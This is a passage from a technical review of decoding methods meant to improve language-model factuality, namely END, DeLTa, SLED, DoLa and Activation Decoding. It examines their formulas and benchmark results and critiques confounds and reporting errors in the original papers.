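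None of these safeguards helps when the model reaches the correct answer early. Suppose the right token has a probability of 60 per cent at all eight layers, while a wrong one stays near zero until the last layer, where it rises to 10 per cent. The right token has the maximum entropy, so even at λ = 1 its score falls to 0.075, below the wrong token's 0.10. Wu and colleagues reply that such cases are rare, because the most probable tokens usually have low entropy too. They illustrate this with the candidates for the first token of an answer about the biggest US airline. But if the most probable tokens usually have low entropy, then entropy adds little information to the final probability.

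A sudden rise in probability doesn't always indicate the true answer, either. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) gives the example of a question about what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name. An intermediate layer favored the true answer, that cats can't ask, but the last layer favored "catnip". END would raise the score of "catnip" because its probability rises late. It might also raise the true answer's score, since a peak in the middle layers lowers the entropy too, so the final probabilities could still determine which answer is chosen.

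### Results on TruthfulQA

Each cell gives the percentage under greedy decoding, then under END.

| Model | True | Informative | Truthful and informative | Refusals | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 58.4 → 66.7 | 80.5 → 94.1 | 39.4 → 61.2 | 20.3 → 5.5 | 33.5 → 34.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 60.5 → 66.6 | 86.5 → 96.2 | 47.4 → 63.0 | 13.6 → 2.6 | 35.3 → 35.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 63.7 → 69.2 | 73.9 → 92.0 | 37.7 → 62.6 | 26.8 → 7.2 | 37.3 → 37.6 |
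| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 70.3 → 76.9 | 80.4 → 96.9 | 51.2 → 74.1 | 26.1 → 5.3 | 48.7 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 73.6 → 70.8 | 66.8 → 88.9 | 40.8 → 62.1 | 34.2 → 8.6 | 42.8 → 42.8 |

The open-ended gains of 16 to 25 points are very large. On four of the five models, the share of true answers rose even though refusals, which count as true, became much rarer. This is better than Activation Decoding's result. On the fifth model, Qwen, the share of true answers fell by 2.8 points, although the paper prints the lower figure in bold as an improvement. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, END's combined score was 12 points above DoLa's.

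Wu and colleagues think that END makes answers more informative because it favours names, dates and other specific words throughout the sentence. Their examples fit this, but also suggest that the added detail may be wrong. When asked what happens to a carp that swims up the waterfall on the Yellow River, the model refused to answer under greedy decoding, but under END it said that a drop in water pressure at the top would probably kill the fish. Wu and colleagues call this reasonable and truthful, though it looks like an invented explanation. When asked about Nixon's "I am not a crook", the model gave the date and the name of his chief of staff, but described the Watergate break-in as a way of covering up other crimes. An automatic judge may well miss such errors.

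The multiple-choice scores barely changed. The largest MC1 gain, 0.9 points, amounts to about seven questions, and MC2 and MC3 rose by at most 0.8 points. The smaller λ in these tests may be one reason.

END also failed on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, an earlier version of the model, where it disrupted open-ended generation. Wu and colleagues infer that the method needs a model whose original predictions are reliable.

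### FACTOR and question answering

These tests used only LLaMA-2-7B-chat. The question-answering scores are exact matches.

| | Greedy | DoLa | END |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, Expert | 64.8 | 47.9 | 66.5 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.7 | 61.7 | 65.6 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.0 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| TriviaQA | 44.4 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 | 22.7 | 24.0 |

The gains on FACTOR are slight. The Expert set has only 236 examples, so a gain of 1.7 points is four more correct answers. The gains in question answering are larger and slightly exceed Activation Decoding's. SLED's scores for the same model are higher still, by 0.7 and 0.4 points, but they come from a different paper. Wu and colleagues did not include SLED in their comparison.

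The paper has no ablations. It doesn't compare cross-layer entropy with a simpler measure, such as the rise in probability from the first layer of the range to the last, or test the candidate filter alone. The second test would be useful because *PruneCD* found that varying END's filter threshold had little effect on open-ended answers but notably improved the multiple-choice scores. As with SLED, some of the multiple-choice gain may therefore have nothing to do with the layers.

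### Later tests by other groups

*PruneCD* (September 2025) reports tests of a new implementation of END, tuned over the ranges that Wu and colleagues had used. A year later, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, included END as a baseline for a method of their own. All three groups tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on open-ended TruthfulQA, with these truthful-and-informative scores:

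| | Greedy | DoLa | END |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 51.2 | not tested | 74.1 |
| *PruneCD* | 59.8 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| Ryu and colleagues | 41.6 | 43.0 | 43.1 |

END raises scores by 1.5 to 23 points, and it is level with DoLa in the two tests that include both. Each score in the *PruneCD* row is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

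In the *PruneCD* tests, END did clearly worse than DoLa on three Llama 3 models. With the 8B model, the score was 37.3 under greedy decoding, 41.4 with END and 52.6 with DoLa. With the 3B model, END lowered the score from 37.9 to 35.1 and GSM8K accuracy from 66.0 to 61.8 per cent. The gains in question answering also disappeared, as END changed the four models' exact-match scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by at most 0.25 points.

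Ryu and colleagues found that END lowered the exact-match score on TriviaQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 35.7 to 24.6 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 35.2 to 13.5 with Mistral. The *PruneCD* tests had shown almost no change with these two models. On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in longer texts, their scores fell from 47.1 to 37.2 and from 47.0 to 21.6, respectively. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the losses were 2 to 3 points on both benchmarks.

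Differences in λ could explain much of this disagreement, since the values for open-ended answers are 2 to 12 times those for question answering. Differences between implementations could also contribute, because the printed formula and the description of the filter both need correcting before anyone can run the method.

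## March 2025: fitting a line through the logit trajectory

Unlike END, DeLTa (Decoding by Logit Trajectory-based approach) uses the order of the layers. It fits a straight line to each token's logits over the last few layers, and the line's value at the end of the network, or just past it, becomes the token's new logit. He et al., a group centred on Kyoto University, released a preprint in March 2025, and an expanded version appeared at a workshop that November.

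Das and colleagues had extrapolated probabilities a year earlier. DeLTa avoids one difficulty of their method, that of keeping the probabilities valid, because it extrapolates logits, which can take any value, and applies the softmax afterwards. DeLTa is also simpler, with no trigger and no test for a consistent trend.

### The algorithm

For each new token of the text, DeLTa goes through four steps:

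1. It reads the logits of every layer from a chosen middle layer, *N*<sub>mid</sub>, to the last layer, *N*.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, it fits a least-squares line that predicts the logit from the layer number.
3. It reads each line at a virtual layer *L*, which need not be a whole number.
4. It applies DoLa's candidate filter with the usual threshold of 0.1, gives the excluded tokens a probability of 0, and applies softmax to the rest.

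With *j* for the layer number and a bar for an average over the window, the second and third steps are

$$\hat\beta_1=\frac{\sum_{j}(j-\bar j)\,\mathrm{logit}_j}{\sum_{j}(j-\bar j)^2}\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{logit}}_L=\overline{\mathrm{logit}}+\hat\beta_1\,(L-\bar j)$$

In the invented British Columbia example, a window over layers 30 to 32 gives these lines:

| | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | Layer 32 (last) | Slope | Line at 32 | Line at 32.5 | Line at 33 |
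|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Victoria | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 5.83 | 6.53 | 7.23 |

The two lines cross at about layer 32.2, and at layer 33 Victoria leads by 0.73. After the filter removes Toronto, softmax gives Victoria a probability of 68 per cent, which is lower than under DoLa.

### The fitted value is a weighted sum of layers

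Every token's line uses the same layer numbers, so the least-squares formula combines the layers in the same way for every token. The fitted value is a weighted sum of the token's logits, with fixed weights:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{logit}}_L=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{logit}_j\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(L-\bar j)(j-\bar j)}{\sum_i (i-\bar j)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of layers in the window. For layers 30 to 32 and a virtual layer 33, the weights are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Victoria's new logit is therefore −2/3 × 3.0 + 1/3 × 4.5 + 4/3 × 5.8 = 7.23, as before.

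The weights always add up to 1, which allows another way of writing the sum:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{logit}}_L=\mathrm{logit}_N-\sum_{j<N} w_j\,(\mathrm{logit}_N-\mathrm{logit}_j)$$

In the example, DeLTa starts from the final logit, adds two thirds of the rise since layer 30 and subtracts one third of the rise since layer 31. Like a two-point extrapolation, this adds a contrast between late and early layers to the final score, but it spreads the contrast over several layers.

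A longer window weakens the contrast and makes the result depend less on any single readout. With layers 28 to 32 and the same virtual layer 33, the weights are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

### Most of the experiments did not extrapolate

The illustration at the start of the paper shows a virtual 33rd layer for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, but He and colleagues tested only two virtual layers, *N* and *N* + 0.5, along with six middle layers, from *N* − 6 to *N* − 1. For each model and benchmark, they picked the combination that scored best on validation questions. In 13 of 15 cases, the chosen virtual layer was *N*, the model's last layer. They acknowledge this, writing that smoothing worked best everywhere except on TruthfulQA.

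Smoothing corrects the logits differently from extrapolation. When a line is fitted to layers 28 to 32 and read at layer 32, the weights on the five logits are −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A logit that rises linearly across these layers is unchanged, while one that stays flat until layer 31 and then rises by 1 keeps only 0.6 of that rise. Smoothing therefore discounts sudden changes in the last layer, whereas END raises a token's score for a late jump and DoLa counts the jump in full. Smoothing also wouldn't help with the capital of British Columbia, because Vancouver's line is still above Victoria's at layer 32.

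In five of the 15 cases, DeLTa only filters. If the window contains only the last two layers, the line passes exactly through both points, so its value at layer *N* is the original final logit.

The choice among the twelve combinations probably depended a lot on chance. For TruthfulQA, the validation set was a tenth of the test data, or about 82 questions, and a score on so few questions has a standard error of more than 5 points. For Mistral-7B, the selected middle layer was different for each of the five benchmarks, ranging from 26 to 31. He et al. conclude that the selected values are largely consistent and that DeLTa doesn't depend on specific datasets or models, but they don't test a single setting on all the benchmarks.

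### Results beside a filter-only baseline

The paper includes a baseline that most of this literature lacks, the ordinary final-layer probabilities with only the candidate filter applied. The next table compares it with DeLTa. The TruthfulQA rows give the truthful-and-informative score, and the other rows give accuracy. The second column shows the layers in the window and the layer at which DeLTa evaluated the fitted line. The two DoLa figures are for premature layers from the lower and the upper half of the network.

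| Model and benchmark | Window, read at | Ordinary | Filter only | DoLa, lower / upper | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 26–28, 28.5 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 62.9 / 55.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 27–28, 28 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 41.9 / 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 27–28, 28 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 12.8 / 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 25–28, 28 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 73.8 / 67.7 | 81.2 |
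| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 27–28, 28 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 76.3 / 67.9 | 81.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, TruthfulQA | 31–32, 32.5 | 53.8 | 40.9 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, TriviaQA | 28–32, 32 | 51.3 | 54.5 | 53.2 / 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Natural Questions | 27–32, 32 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 17.2 / 17.0 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, StrategyQA | 29–32, 32 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 69.3 / 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, GSM8K | 26–32, 32 | 31.0 | 35.8 | 33.4 / 33.7 | 38.2 |
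| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 30–32, 32 | 44.0 | 46.9 | 48.2 / 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 31–32, 32 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 / 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 31–32, 32 | 14.0 | 16.4 | 15.6 / 15.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrategyQA | 28–32, 32 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 66.4 / 64.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 28–32, 32 | 42.8 | 47.8 | 46.1 / 45.9 | 50.1 |

DeLTa beats ordinary decoding in 14 of 15 rows and both versions of DoLa in all 15. The filter alone also beats both versions of DoLa in ten rows. DoLa includes the same filter, so its contrast usually made results worse in this set-up.

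The filter-only baseline also accounts for much of DeLTa's advantage over ordinary decoding. These are the largest gains that the paper claims on each benchmark, in percentage points:

| | Total gain | Filter-only baseline | Added by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| StrategyQA, Llama | 8.1 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
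| GSM8K, Llama | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

Fitting the line does not improve results on the two question-answering benchmarks. DeLTa ties with the filter for Qwen and Llama, for which the two-layer window had been selected using the validation questions, and does slightly worse for Mistral. The March preprint presented Qwen's tie on TriviaQA as a sign that DeLTa extracts knowledge beyond what filtering does. The November version drops this claim and explains that the two methods' logits coincide and that answers of a few tokens leave little room for adjustment.

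The same coincidence undercuts the paper's worked examples, which are GSM8K problems that Qwen gets wrong under ordinary decoding and right with DeLTa. For Qwen on GSM8K, the selected window was layers 27 to 28, read at layer 28. With that setting, the logit trajectory played no part in the corrections. In one example, a puppy eats one cup of food a day for 180 days and two cups a day after that, and a bag holds 110 cups. The ordinary answer includes only the first 180 days and gives two bags for the year, while the DeLTa answer gives the correct total of five.

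### How a filter can raise accuracy

The candidate filter can't change the output under greedy decoding because the top token always passes, so its gains of up to 5 points must have another explanation.

According to the paper's appendix, all methods used a temperature of 0.9, limited the choice to the 50 most probable tokens (top-*k*), and kept the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability (top-*p*). These are settings for sampling, in which the program draws the next token at random, weighted by probability, so the baseline evidently sometimes picked an improbable token by chance.

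In that setting a filter matters a great deal. Suppose the top token has 60 per cent of the probability and many others share the rest, none with more than 5 per cent. Sampling will pick one of the others 40 per cent of the time. The filter excludes every token below 6 per cent, so only the top one remains. Over a long chain of reasoning, even small risks add up. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being an error that ruins the answer, a 100-token answer has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Filtering makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, which would probably have produced much of the same gain.

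The baseline also differs from the other methods in its penalty on repeated tokens, which He and colleagues set to 1.0 (no penalty) for ordinary decoding and 1.2 for the filter, DoLa and DeLTa. Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that a change of this size can move StrategyQA scores by several points. So even the "filter only" column reflects both the filter and the penalty. If the runs were greedy despite the listed settings, the penalty would have to account for nearly all the difference between the two baselines.

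The headline gains therefore combine the effects of the fitted line, the filter applied to random sampling, and the repetition penalty. They aren't comparable with the gains that Zhang and colleagues or Wu and colleagues reported over greedy decoding.

### What the line itself adds

Comparing DeLTa with the filter-only baseline is much cleaner, because both used the same filter, penalty and sampling settings. DeLTa is ahead by 2.8 to 6.1 points on StrategyQA and by 2.0 to 6.1 on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, it is ahead by 2.3 points for Llama and 2.4 for Mistral.

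The StrategyQA result for Llama, 72.1 against 66.0, is the strongest evidence for the method. Even with only a thousand test questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It came from smoothing over layers 28 to 32, with 60 per cent of the weight on the last layer's logit. This suggests that discounting sudden last-layer changes can help a model reason, but it isn't evidence for the idea behind extrapolation, that a deeper network would have continued the trend.

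Fitting a line can widen or narrow the gaps between logits as well as reorder the tokens. In sampled text, wider gaps act like a lower temperature and reduce random errors, which could also explain the result. If a token's lead is 1 at one layer and 2 at the next, extending the line one more layer gives a lead of 3, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 1.5. Running both methods with greedy decoding would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

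The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret. Mistral's score fell from 53.8 under ordinary decoding to 47.0 with DeLTa, a loss that He and colleagues don't discuss. The filter-only baseline scored 40.9, so adding the line recovered 6.1 of the 12.9 points lost. Both versions of DoLa scored 42.9. All four methods share the filter and the penalty, so one or both probably caused the drop. With the filter, the share of true answers rose from 56.3 to 59.4 per cent, while the share of informative answers fell from 95.3 to 81.1 per cent. The model seems to have refused more often, perhaps because "I have no comment" is often the most probable answer and random sampling tends to miss it.

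With Llama, DeLTa beats the best baseline, DoLa with upper layers, by 0.4 points, or about three questions. The paper reports a lead of 2 points because it treats the filter as the best baseline, although DoLa with upper layers scored higher, at 48.5.

He and colleagues also ran a Japanese version of TruthfulQA on instruction-tuned models, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| | Ordinary | Filter only | DoLa, lower / upper | DeLTa |
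|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.9 | 63.7 | 63.2 / 62.7 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 28.2 | 34.7 | 27.9 / 28.0 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.7 | 62.7 | 56.2 / 56.5 | 64.1 |

DeLTa scores 4.9 points higher than the filter alone for Qwen and just over one point higher for the other two models. Most of Mistral's 7.7-point gain again appears with the filter alone.

### Are the trajectories straight?

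A straight line is a sensible model only if logits change at a roughly steady rate. To check this, He and colleagues took the 50 tokens with the highest final logits and fitted lines to their logits from various starting layers through the last one. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in a token's logits that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The average R² for Llama-3.1-8B reached about 0.9 near the last layer. Over the last four or five layers, the averages were around 0.8. Llama's average tended to fall below 0.6 for windows that started at lower layers, and some models showed a dip at about layer 20. Mistral and Qwen generally had straighter trajectories than Llama, and Mistral's varied least from token to token. Straighter trajectories didn't predict larger gains, though, since Llama had the largest gain over the filter on StrategyQA.

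Part of the rise in R² towards the last layer is automatic, because windows that start later are shorter, and a line can fit any two points perfectly. Even if a token's logit took purely random steps of similar size from layer to layer, a line through three layers would have an average R² of about 0.63. An average of 0.9 is still well above that, but comparing windows of equal length at different depths would be needed to separate the effect of straighter trajectories in late layers from that of shorter windows.

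A good fit inside the window also doesn't show that the line can predict logits outside it. A more direct test would fit the line without the last layer and check how well it predicts that layer's logits. The paper instead shows that answers on TruthfulQA get better with depth when decoded directly from each of the eight layers before the last. This supports giving later layers more weight, but it can't show that the improvement would continue past the last layer.

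Dong, Wang and Jin (2026) later found a similar degree of straightness in *Route, Don't Fix*. They fitted lines from half depth to the last layer and got an average R² of 0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.53 for Qwen2.5-14B. Restricting the fit to the last 30 per cent of layers lowered the Qwen figure to 0.44, so R² doesn't always rise towards the end of a network.

Dong and colleagues' results also show that R² is a poor guide to whether a correction will work. They combined a DoLa-style contrast with extrapolation by one layer and used greedy decoding, which rules out the sampling effects in the DeLTa tests. The combination raised TruthfulQA accuracy by about 11 points on both Llama models. On Qwen2.5-14B, whose R² was almost the same, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The comparison doesn't test extrapolation without the contrast,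 so how much of the gain on Llama came from extrapolation is unknown.

### A parabola instead of a line

He and colleagues also replaced the line with a quadratic curve, which can follow a trajectory that speeds up or slows down. On TruthfulQA this lowered the truthful-and-informative score from 65.4 to 45.2 for Qwen, from 47.0 to 35.7 for Mistral and from 48.9 to 38.1 for Llama. They conclude that the extra flexibility harms generalisation.

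The size of the harm is uncertain. Qwen's score of 45.2 must be an error, because 64.7 per cent of its answers were true and 94.3 per cent were informative, so at least 59 per cent must have been both. The curves also can't all have used the same windows and virtual layers as the line, and the paper doesn't give the ones they used. Llama's window for TruthfulQA has three layers, and a parabola passes exactly through any three points, so reading it at the last layer would have reproduced the filter-only baseline, which scored 46.9. Mistral's window has only two layers, too few to determine a parabola.

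The paper's clearest example of successful extrapolation also lies outside the tested settings. Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether "about 320 million" correctly answers a question about the population of "the country". The paper counts "no" as right, presumably because the question doesn't name a country, but the model ranked "yes" higher. The fitted lines still had "yes" ahead at layer 28, the last layer, for every choice of middle layer. At layer 29, they had "no" ahead once the window started at about layer 23 or later. Layer 29 is one layer past the end, twice as far as any setting in the benchmark experiments.

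## 2025: what other groups and newer models showed

Almost all the large gains for these methods come from their inventors' own tests. In 2025 Google published new results for SLED, and four other groups tested some of the methods, mostly on newer models. Three of the four were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to look for the settings that suit the older methods best:

- Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University and the University of California, Davis, developed ActLCD (Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding), which trains a small network by reinforcement learning to decide at each token whether to apply DoLa's contrast.
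- Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*, deliberately weaken the model by hiding punctuation from its early layers and content words from its middle layers, then contrast its normal prediction with the weakened one.
- *PruneCD* contrasts the full model with a copy that skips a few layers.

The fourth group studied confidence estimates and had no decoding method of its own. (Zhang and Wu here are not the first authors of the SLED and END papers.)

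### SLED on newer models

In September 2025, Rashtchian and Juan reported that SLED improves the accuracy of Gemma 3, Mistral and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. They reported gains of up to 16% on two datasets over both ordinary decoding and DoLa. The individual scores appear only in a chart. The text describes FACTOR and both versions of TruthfulQA, but doesn't identify the two datasets, the model with the largest gain or the settings. It also doesn't specify whether 16% means percentage points, and a maximum doesn't show the typical gain.

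The ActLCD paper contains the most detailed independent test of SLED. Its researchers had to update SLED's code for newer models and asked SLED's inventors for help. As a check, they first repeated the original StrategyQA and GSM8K tests on four LLaMA 2 models. All eight scores came within about 0.6 points of the originals. But SLED's original gains over greedy decoding in these tests were only 0.1 to 1 point, and three of the new scores are below the original greedy scores.

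Zhang and colleagues then tested five models from 2024. Each cell gives the results for greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED, in that order.

| Model | Truthful and informative | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 / 40.8 / 27.5 | 67.8 / 69.2 / 67.4 | 56.0 / 56.2 / 56.7 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 56.1 / 48.4 / 41.9 | 69.6 / 67.4 / 70.5 | 60.1 / 57.0 / 61.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 37.9 / 51.8 / 38.0 | 73.5 / 71.0 / 73.4 | 53.2 / 51.1 / 53.5 |
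| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 28.1 / 41.8 / 29.4 | 74.8 / 73.5 / 74.9 | 82.1 / 81.2 / 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 42.4 / 44.7 / 39.8 | 69.7 / 70.6 / 69.9 | 70.4 / 66.2 / 69.0 |

SLED had raised the truthful-and-informative score by 10 to 29 points on the LLaMA 2 models. Here it made almost no difference on three models and lowered the score by 2.6 points on DeepSeek and 14 on GLM-4. The drop on GLM-4 was mostly due to the share of informative answers falling from 87 to 68 per cent. DoLa did well on the truthful-and-informative score, except on GLM-4, but lowered GSM8K accuracy on four of the five models.

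The settings may explain part of SLED's poor result. The ActLCD group tuned SLED's evolution rate and evolution scale on GSM8K and seems to have used the same values on the other benchmarks. They also restricted SLED to either the lower or the upper half of the layers, although it is designed to use all of them. The check on LLaMA 2 didn't include open-ended TruthfulQA, so it can't show whether the updated code reproduces SLED's largest effect. The new result is a reason to doubt that SLED's open-ended gains carry over to other models without retuning, but it doesn't refute the original measurements.

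For four of the models, the best GSM8K scores in the search are identical to the final scores, so the researchers evidently chose the settings on the same questions they used for the test. The gains on those models are 0.4 to 0.8 points, or 5 to 11 questions, and choosing the best of six combinations of settings could produce gains of that size by chance. When every model uses an evolution rate of 1 and a scale of 10, SLED's scores differ from greedy decoding's by at most 0.2 points.

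The table, by contrast, understates SLED's result on DeepSeek, which partly explains its loss there. It uses the score for a rate of 2, but the search had found a better score of 70.4, level with greedy decoding, at a rate of 1.

Raising the rate from 2 to 3, with the scale at 10, reduced accuracy from 56.7 to 36.7 per cent on Llama and from 53.5 to 36.6 per cent on Mistral, but by only 1.5 points on Gemma. Anyone who applies SLED to a new model therefore has to check the rate, even if the potential gain is small.

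### Long answers, software packages and everyday scenes

Most tests of these methods use short answers, but the ActLCD paper also uses 120 prompts from LongFact, which ask for long, factual answers. A language model split each answer into separate claims and judged whether each was true. Precision was the share of claims that were true, and recall was the number of true claims divided by 128.

SLED lowered recall on all five models. On Llama, the average number of true claims per answer fell from about 118 to 101, while precision stayed near 84 per cent. Zhang and colleagues infer that SLED tends to end answers early. DoLa also reduced recall on Llama, to about 107 true claims, but raised it slightly on three other models. Neither method changed precision by more than 1 point on any model, so neither made long answers noticeably more accurate in this test.

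Another test asked models to recommend Python or JavaScript packages and measured the share that did not exist. Across 18 combinations of model and language, SLED produced a smaller share of invented packages than greedy decoding in nine, a larger share in eight and the same share in one. Its largest improvement was on Llama in Python, from 23 to 19 per cent. DoLa's effects were larger but just as inconsistent. It cut the JavaScript rate from 14.4 to 8.1 per cent for Gemma 2 and raised it from 12.9 to 22.4 per cent for CodeGemma, a related model trained for programming.

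*LayerCake* found clearer losses on two multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, and the Expert set of FACTOR. The cells again give results for greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED.

| Model | MC1 | HellaSwag | FACTOR, Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 34.2 / 33.4 / 35.1 | 75.7 / 74.6 / 67.8 | 63.6 / 47.0 / 52.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 34.7 / 29.9 / 35.2 | 79.1 / 49.2 / 71.7 | 67.8 / 44.9 / 64.8 |
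| LLaMA-3-8B | 34.7 / 34.2 / 36.0 | 79.7 / 79.7 / 73.1 | 67.0 / 55.5 / 64.0 |

HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so SLED's losses of 6.5 to 7.9 points are not due to chance. SLED's restriction to the top *k* tokens may be one reason, because a longer continuation is more likely to include a token outside the top *k* and score below a shorter one. This explains the losses on FACTOR less easily, since its true and false sentences differ only by a small edit. On the small Expert set, the two 3-point losses are only seven examples each, but the 11-point loss on LLaMA-2-7B is 26.

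SLED's original FACTOR gains were probably measured on the Wikipedia passages, so they may not extend to other kinds of text. DoLa's large losses on the Expert set are consistent with the result in the END paper.

*LayerCake* also tested question answering on LLaMA-2-7B. SLED raised the exact-match score on TriviaQA from 41.1 to 42.3 and added 0.2 points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. DoLa changed each of the three scores by only 0.03 points. SLED's inventors had found gains of 1.3 to 3.2 points on these datasets, but with the chat version of the model.

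### Activation Decoding and DoLa on Llama 3

*LayerCake* cites END and Activation Decoding but doesn't test them. *PruneCD* tests both. END did poorly on the Llama 3 models, but Activation Decoding did better than its earlier tests suggested. Each cell in this table gives the result for greedy decoding, then for Activation Decoding.

| Model | True | Truthful and informative | MC1 | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
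|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.9 → 83.7 | 37.3 → 45.4 | 38.6 → 36.3 | 67.0 → 67.4 | 75.4 → 75.7 | 77.2 → 78.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84.8 → 74.2 | 37.9 → 54.9 | 31.0 → 33.5 | 52.3 → 53.4 | 67.0 → 68.7 | 66.0 → 68.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.4 → 58.1 | 37.6 → 45.4 | 26.8 → 27.0 | 33.4 → 33.5 | 59.2 → 61.5 | 35.9 → 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 78.2 → 77.1 | 59.8 → 68.0 | 47.1 → 43.5 | 65.6 → 65.8 | 73.7 → 74.0 | 51.6 → 52.3 |

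As with LLaMA 2, Activation Decoding makes the models' open-ended answers more informative but reduces the share of true answers on all four models, by 15 points on the smallest. It also raises every StrategyQA and GSM8K score, by 0.3 to 2.8 points, although Li, You and colleagues found losses on all nine of their measures with LLaMA-3-8B.

Tuning is a likely reason for this disagreement. *PruneCD* ran the official code and chose the layer and strength separately for each benchmark. In a second test on the three Llama models, it chose the layer once, using TruthfulQA's MC1, and tuned only the strength for each task. The 8B model's StrategyQA score then fell to 74.7, below greedy decoding, and the 3B model's 2.8-point gain on GSM8K disappeared. The GSM8K gains on the other two models remained.

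*PruneCD* also casts doubt on whether DoLa works as intended in newer models. DoLa is meant to choose different premature layers for different tokens, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it consistently chose the lowest layer allowed. This was layer 16 when the range was the upper half of the network and layer 0 when it was the lower half.

The prediction from that layer also contained very little information. Across 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, with the upper half of the layers as the range, its average entropy was 11.75. The maximum for Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the prediction was almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of its top 25 tokens was among the final layer's top 25. Omitting the final normalisation from the readout could produce this result, but the paper doesn't investigate the cause.

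DoLa raised the truthful-and-informative score on this model from 37.3 to 52.6, even though the ranking should barely change if DoLa subtracts almost the same amount from every token. The penalty on repeated tokens, which *PruneCD* set to 1.2, is another possible cause. The TruthfulQA prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. If the penalty covers words in the prompt, as such penalties often do, it makes that reply less likely regardless of the contrast. This would fit the results, because informative answers rose from 42 to 66 per cent while true ones fell from 89 to 79. The explanation is a guess, and it assumes that the greedy baseline had no penalty, which the paper doesn't specify. A greedy run with the same penalty would test it.

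### What DoLa and SLED do to confidence

If a model's probabilities are a good guide to the uncertainty of its outputs, a system can reject the least certain ones and pass them to a person. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested how nine decoding methods, including DoLa and SLED, affect how well the probabilities indicate uncertainty. The tests covered question answering (TriviaQA), news summarization, German-to-English translation, and programming (HumanEval, a set of 164 problems).

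They measured uncertainty as the negative log-probability of the whole output and as the average entropy of the model's predictions across tokens. They then calculated the prediction–rejection ratio, which compares rejecting the most uncertain outputs first with the ideal order, rejecting the worst outputs first. A ratio of 100 means that the uncertainty order matches the ideal, and a negative ratio means that good outputs tend to be rejected before bad ones.

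This table gives each model's average ratio across tasks and quality measures, first under greedy decoding and then under DoLa. The averages for LLaMA-2-7B-chat are calculated from the individual scores because the paper's printed averages don't match them.

| Model | Using output probability | Using token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 24.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 14.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 30.2 → 34.4 | 29.4 → 18.1 |
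| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 23.6 → 19.7 | 22.4 → 18.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 30.5 → 30.8 | 26.8 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.9 → 26.1 | 28.2 → 25.0 |
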